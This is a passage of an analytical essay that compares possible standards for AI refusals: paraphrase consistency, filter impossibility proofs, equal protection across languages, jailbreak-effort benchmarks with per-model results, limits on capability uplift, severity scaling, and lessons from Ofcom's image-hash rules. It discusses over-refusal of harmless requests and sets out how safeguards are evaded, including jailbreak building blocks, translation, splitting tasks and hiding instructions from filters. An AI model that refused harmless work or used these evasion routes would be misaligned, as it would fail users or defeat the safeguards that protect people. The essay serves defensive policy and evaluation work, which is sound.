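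Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line reliably. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) points out that the Court held that illegality lies in "the message conveyed", not in a particular combination of words, and that critics think only people can interpret a message. *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019) notes that national courts now have to define equivalence for themselves. Today's language models can recognise far more paraphrases than the search tools of 2019 could, but the 2019 ruling does not settle whether a language model's judgement would count as the platform's own assessment.

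In Britain, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) addresses how well matching should work. Its measure ICU C14 asks services to look for intimate image abuse in publicly shared pictures and videos. The measure applies to large services at medium or high risk, and to high-risk services that specialise in pornography, share files or have more than 700,000 monthly British users. These services should use perceptual hashes, except for videos when their hash list only allows exact matching.

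The measure leaves the match threshold to each provider, which has to find "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", considering how common the abuse is on its service, what share of its matches are false and how well it catches the false ones. The provider should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose that balance.

Some lists contain hashes of pictures that nobody has checked. The first time an upload matches one of these hashes, the provider should review the upload before deciding whether to remove it. It may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. Human moderators should still check an appropriate proportion of matches, taking into account the severity of the harm and how a wrong decision would affect the uploader. Users can appeal, and a provider that finds a wrong hash should try to get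 it removed from the list.

ICU C14 has been in force since 30 September 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Figueiredo (2026) explains in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* that a service can comply without following the measure if it shows that its alternative meets the same duties.

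### The same answer to every equivalent request

The simplest standard would be for a language model to give equivalent requests the same answer. Tests such as ParaGuard use roughly this standard, because they count a refusal as a fault when the model has answered a close paraphrase. Anthropic's constitution contains a similar standard, that the model should choose one response for everyone who might send a given message, but this does not cover paraphrases of the message.

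Fairness and safety both support this standard. If a model helps or refuses depending on how a request is worded, its refusals mostly stop people who ask bluntly or give up after one try. It also treats two honest people with the same need differently for no good reason.

A standard that requires a model to refuse every variant of a request becomes harder to meet as variants are added. For a model to have a 95% chance of refusing all 20 variants of a request, it has to refuse each one 99.74% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. With 200 variants, the figure is 99.97%. A tester could therefore make almost any model fail by writing more variants. The standard is usable only once somebody specifies the set of variants and how many failures are acceptable.

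Somebody also has to decide which requests the model should refuse, because two classifiers can each be consistent under rewording and still protect people from different things. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which three safety classifiers judged 257,210 sentences that simpler filters had let through. One classifier marked 3,921 of them unsafe and another marked 10,800, so the two disagreed on at least 6,879 sentences.

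A more basic objection is that context ought to change answers. A doctor's question about a lethal dose differs from the same question in a message full of despair. To separate good reasons for a different answer from bad ones, let $p$ be the chance that the person asking will do harm with the answer, $H$ the harm they would do, and $C$ the cost of refusing someone honest. Refusing is the better policy when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means when

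$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Rewording a request justifies a different answer if it changes one of these three quantities enough. Asking for an explanation instead of working instructions lowers $H$. Mentioning last night's dinner when asking for a restaurant review lowers $p$. Translating the request into Portuguese or turning a command into a question normally changes none of them, so a different answer is a failure.

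A claim that nobody can check should affect $p$ only while few dishonest people make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a restaurant review, and 100 of them have never been there. If half of the 900 real customers mention their dinner and only ten of the others do, about 2% of those who mention it are lying. If all 100 learn that mentioning a dinner gets them help and start doing so, the share rises to 18%, compared with 10% among everyone who asks. That risk is acceptable for restaurant reviews, but a model should give such claims little weight when the possible harm is severe, especially since Cisco Talos found that criminals already use them.

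A weaker standard that meets the objection is that a model should give the same answer to requests that seek the same help and give the same evidence about who is asking. The standard should specify a failure rate and the set of variants it applies to. It still doesn't cover tasks split across several requests.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several proofs show that no filter can, in general, bring the failure rate to zero, which is a reason to accept a standard that allows some failures. These proofs are easy to misread, however.

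*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments against filtering a model's output by its meaning. The first concerns programs. A filter that could always tell whether a program will do harm when it runs could also tell whether any program $P$ finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs $P$ and then deletes the user's files, since the new program does its damage only if $P$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for all programs, whether they finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

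Their second argument applies even to short texts. If the user and the model share a reversible code that the filter doesn't know, any permitted text could be the coded form of a forbidden one. A filter that also had to block coded forms of forbidden content would therefore have to block everything or allow everything.

This second proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover filters that also read the request, where the user may have had to explain the code. It also does not cover filters that use the model's internal activations. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the request and use activations, which makes the result much less discouraging than it was in 2023. The proof also treats every possible code as a threat, however unlikely anyone is to use it.

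Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine, in a finite time, whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that do harm when they run is not. Any filter that blocks all of those programs must also block infinitely many harmless texts.

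A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show this with an impractical filter. It uses a finite collection of texts that covers 99.9% of what the model normally writes, correctly sorted into permitted and forbidden texts. It passes the permitted ones and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of ordinary output, whatever the policy. The theorem does not make the sorting any easier, but it also sets no minimum error rate. If the model's answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle.

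A low average error rate is no protection against someone who looks for the mistakes. If a share $\alpha$ of uses come from attackers, each gets a forbidden answer with probability $\sigma$, and each such answer does at least $\lambda$ of damage, the expected damage per use is at least

$$\alpha\sigma\lambda.$$

If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 10% of those attacks succeed, a service that handles a million requests gives ten harmful answers, however well its filter works on ordinary traffic.

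*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a third proof, which relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It constructs a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can pick out the dangerous requests. The harmful instruction is hidden inside a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so it can't detect that there is an instruction inside.

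Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence, so an outside filter can never be enough. They grant that the model they construct may be contrived, and their proof does not show how often real users could hide requests from a filter on a real model. Still, it is a reason to distrust a design in which a small, low-compute filter is the only protection for a much more capable model.

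All these proofs rule out a promise that a model will never help with some kind of harm, however anyone asks. They still allow a promise that, under stated conditions, it will rarely help. Amer and colleagues recommend writing policies in that form, stating the tolerated error rate, the kind of use and attacker assumed, and who reviews the mistakes. The earlier result on unlinkable accounts also sets a minimum attack success rate for a given number of blocked harmless requests.

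A rule about actions can sometimes be enforced exactly, even when a rule about meaning can't. No filter can recognise every fake restaurant review, but a monitor program can stop an AI agent from posting any review until a person has approved it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. A monitor has much less to control in a chatbot that only writes text.

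### Equal protection in every language

Government institutes come closest to applying a standard of equal protection across languages. The joint tests led by Singapore compared each language with English, and the Korea AI Safety Institute helped rerun MultiJail on newer models, but neither exercise set a pass mark.

The case for protecting users equally in every language starts with people who don't write in English. A Bengali speaker who gets dangerous advice in her own language has not tried to evade anything, and a developer that sells its service in Bangladesh has no good excuse for protecting her less. Equal protection also matters against deliberate misuse, because an attacker with a translator can switch to a language in which the refusal fails.

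A developer could make a model equally safe across languages without helping anyone, for example by letting the English version get worse. It could also make the model refuse more of everything in the weaker language. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of forbidden requests in both English and Swahili, but refuses 5% of harmless requests in English and 20% in Swahili. Swahili speakers get equal protection against harm but much worse service. Something similar has already happened in Korean, where closed models refused borderline but harmless requests about twice as often as in English.

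It is also hard to show that failure rates are equal across languages. With 300 forbidden requests in each language, failure rates of 2% and 4% differ by only about one and a half standard errors. A developer who ran a small test could therefore report no significant difference even if the model failed twice as often in one language as in the other.

A better rule limits both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, with the same two limits in every language that a service officially supports. The developer then gains nothing by making the service worse in its best language, and has to supply enough evidence for each language separately. Cost is a fair concern for languages with few speakers online, but a partial correction like the one Aziz and colleagues used needs only a few dozen examples per language.

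The limit on harmful answers should still apply to the most severe requests in languages that a service doesn't officially support, because attackers can use those languages too. The developer could meet the limit by refusing more requests, since fewer people depend on the service in those languages.

### A minimum effort to get past safeguards

A standard for refusals could measure how much effort it takes to get around them, much as manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled person with tools. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on behalf of FAR.AI, a research organisation. A developer meets it if no known or easily found version of certain common jailbreaks reliably produces working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

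They tested four models in July 2026 with jailbreaks assembled from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found by combining the blocks at random, and how many they found with an expert's guidance.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
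|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The argument for this standard is that it requires only what competitors already do. Two developers stopped every jailbreak in the test with defences whose general methods are public, so the other two can't claim that doing so is impossible. The results are also easy for outsiders to understand. A policymaker may not know how to interpret an attack success rate, but can see that a cost of $58 is too low to keep people from getting help with a nerve agent.

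A zero in the table does not rule out successful attacks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and if 0.3% of them (over 300,000) worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model. Their techniques include translation, but they left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and the families they list do not include splitting a task across conversations.

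A single figure for attacker effort can also leave out what happens after the first success. Suppose one service takes an attacker five hours for each of ten requests, while another takes 20 hours for the first and no time for the rest. A tester who records only the first success would rate the second service four times as strong, but an attacker who needs all ten answers would get them from it in 20 hours, compared with 50 hours from the first service.

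*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) avoids this problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one follows principles from the UK AI Security Institute. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents realistic routes to harm. Testers with at least the resources of a novice attacker then try to get the requests answered. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets answered against the time spent, and the whole curve shows whether an early success makes later ones easy.

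The most serious objection is that the effort a jailbreak takes doesn't stay constant. One person may spend a month finding a universal jailbreak and then post it online, after which anyone can use it with no effort. Developers can respond by fixing published jailbreaks quickly and banning accounts that use them, so a standard should also cover how long a known jailbreak keeps working. Testers also have to repeat the measurement with each new model. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

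Attackers can also switch to whichever model is easiest to break. If one capable model costs $58 to break and a rival costs a hundred times as much, the rival's stronger safeguards mainly divert attackers to the first model. No company can provide much protection by meeting the minimum standard alone, which is a good reason to apply it to all developers of comparable models.

### A limit on added harmful capability

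Refusals exist to prevent harm, so a standard could limit how much a model adds to what someone can already do. Google DeepMind applies part of this idea. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company first checks whether a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm, and adds protections against misuse only if it could. Its staff then test the protections by trying to misuse the model themselves, but the company warns that a real attacker may put in far more effort.

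Of the five standards, this one handles split requests best, because it doesn't matter which answer contained the useful part. The information measure in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov and colleagues, shows how much a test for forbidden answers can miss. Going from a guess among four answers to certainty about the right one scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. In biology, a small Mistral model gained an average of 0.95 by splitting questions and 0.43 with an ordinary jailbreak, so a developer that blocked only jailbreaks would not have stopped the larger leak.

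The standard also does not require consistency in refusals that have little benefit. If any library has the answer, withholding it prevents little harm and annoys people who ask. In the inequality above, $H$ should therefore be the harm that answering adds, which may be close to zero even for an alarming question.

It is hard to choose what to compare the model with. Suppose attackers succeed at 30% of a set of tasks with a weak model, and at 70% with either of two new models. Once both new models are available, removing one leaves the success rate at 70%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other provides, although together the two models have added 40 percentage points.

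The opposite problem arises when models are useful only in combination. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each completed almost none of the harmful programming tasks alone, but together they completed 42.7%. Removing either model would lower that rate by at least 40 percentage points, so the two contributions add up to about twice the total. A regulator who divided responsibility by this method would get meaningless shares in both cases.

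To solve most of this problem, the comparison should be with what people could do using only tools that have no working safeguards, such as books, search engines and open models that anyone can modify. A developer would then be responsible for everything its model adds to that baseline, even if a competitor's protected model adds the same. The baseline would rise whenever someone released a stronger open model, and a developer could then relax refusals that no longer prevented anything.

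Measuring the gain is still expensive and uncertain because nobody can safely run the real tasks, and guaranteeing a limit on it is even harder. The standard is therefore practical for a few severe kinds of harm that experts have studied closely, but much less practical for the thousands of ordinary requests that a chatbot refuses.

### Stricter limits for more severe harms

Almost everyone who sets standards in this field makes them stricter for worse harms. FAR.AI's minimum covers only mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind adds safeguards only for severe harm, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 its widest safety margin in biology and computer security. Under Britain's ICU C14, providers should also consider severity when deciding how many matches to have people check.

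One fixed level of strictness would be far too high for restaurant reviews or far too low for nerve agents, because the point at which refusing makes sense depends on how much harm an answer could do. If answering someone who would misuse the answer does four times as much harm as refusing an honest person, refusing makes sense when more than 20% of the people asking would misuse it. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

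Taken to its extreme, the same reasoning can justify refusing almost anything. A pandemic would do so much harm that even a tiny chance of contributing to one outweighs the annoyance of many students. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately, so a developer can defend nearly any refusal by assuming a slightly higher one. The severity rule therefore has to be paired with a limit on refusals of harmless requests, with separate figures for the groups most affected, such as biologists. Trusted access can serve people whose legitimate work falls inside the blocked area.

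A standard based on severity can also neglect harms that are moderate but common. A $500 fraud is minor next to a chemical attack, but 100,000 such frauds cost victims $50 million. Intimate image abuse harms one victim at a time, but legislators in the United States and Britain considered it serious enough to regulate. Developers mostly set their own severity rankings, and they have a commercial reason to concentrate on rare disasters that would draw regulation and to treat everyday fraud as someone else's responsibility.

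The remedy is to rank kinds of harm by the total damage each is likely to do, given how often it happens, and to publish the ranking so that others can dispute it. Common harms need a weaker guarantee for each request, because one more fake review does little damage. But refusals must still fail rarely enough to make large-scale misuse expensive.

The severity of the harm should determine how strict the other standards are. For an ordinary harm such as a fake review, keeping the failure rate modest across paraphrases and supported languages is enough, and the developer doesn't need to test what an attacker could assemble from many separate conversations. For severe harms, the developer should also measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and how much capability an attacker gains by splitting up a request. These measurements take too much work to repeat for every harm, but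 they are justified where a single failure could be disastrous.

### What carries over from images

The written record would work for refusals almost unchanged. A developer can document each classifier's threshold, how often forbidden requests in a stated set of variants get through, and how often the system refuses their harmless counterparts. It can also explain why it considers that balance right for each kind of harm. Publishing the exact thresholds might help attackers, but a regulator or independent tester could see them in confidence. Britain's measure requires only that the record exist, but even that would be useful because someone would have to choose the balance deliberately.

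Regular review is useful here too, though six months is too long between reviews. A picture's hash stays the same unless the hashing method changes, whereas Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters twice in the three months after its launch. Developers should repeat the tests whenever they change the model or a filter, and also at fixed intervals, because attackers' methods and open models improve even when the service stays the same.

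Developers could adapt the special check on unverified hashes for changes to their filters. People would read a sample of the first requests a changed filter blocks before letting it run without review. This would probably have revealed within hours that "What is protein?" was being blocked. Reviewers would need a way to protect users' privacy, since a conversation with a chatbot often reveals much more than a picture posted in public.

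Appeals matter more for language models than the American law would suggest. The owner of a wrongly removed picture at least knows which picture it was, while someone whose question a chatbot refuses may not know whether the cause was the subject, the wording or an earlier message. On appeal, the user could submit the conversation for review and get an answer or an explanation. Most people would find this too slow and rephrase the question instead, but one successful appeal can lead the developer to correct a rule that affects thousands. Attackers could use appeals to learn where the boundary is, so appeals about severe harms might need proof of identity.

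A deadline like the Act's 48 hours would only partly work for jailbreaks. A developer could promise to fix a reported jailbreak within a set time, but it can't recall an answer that somebody has already copied. It also can't fix a jailbreak as quickly as a platform can delete a file, because a hasty new filter may block a lot of harmless work.

The fixed list of known items mostly does not transfer to language models, because a list of refused requests would miss new paraphrases and nearly every split task. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same problem with reworded posts and excluded those that require a fresh judgement. A language model can't exclude them, because it has to judge new wordings.

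A list is still useful for testing. A developer can save its variant sets and their harmless counterparts and run them on every new version of the model. It should keep part of this collection out of the training data and replace old variants regularly. Otherwise the model may learn those wordings, and the test would show little about how it handles others.
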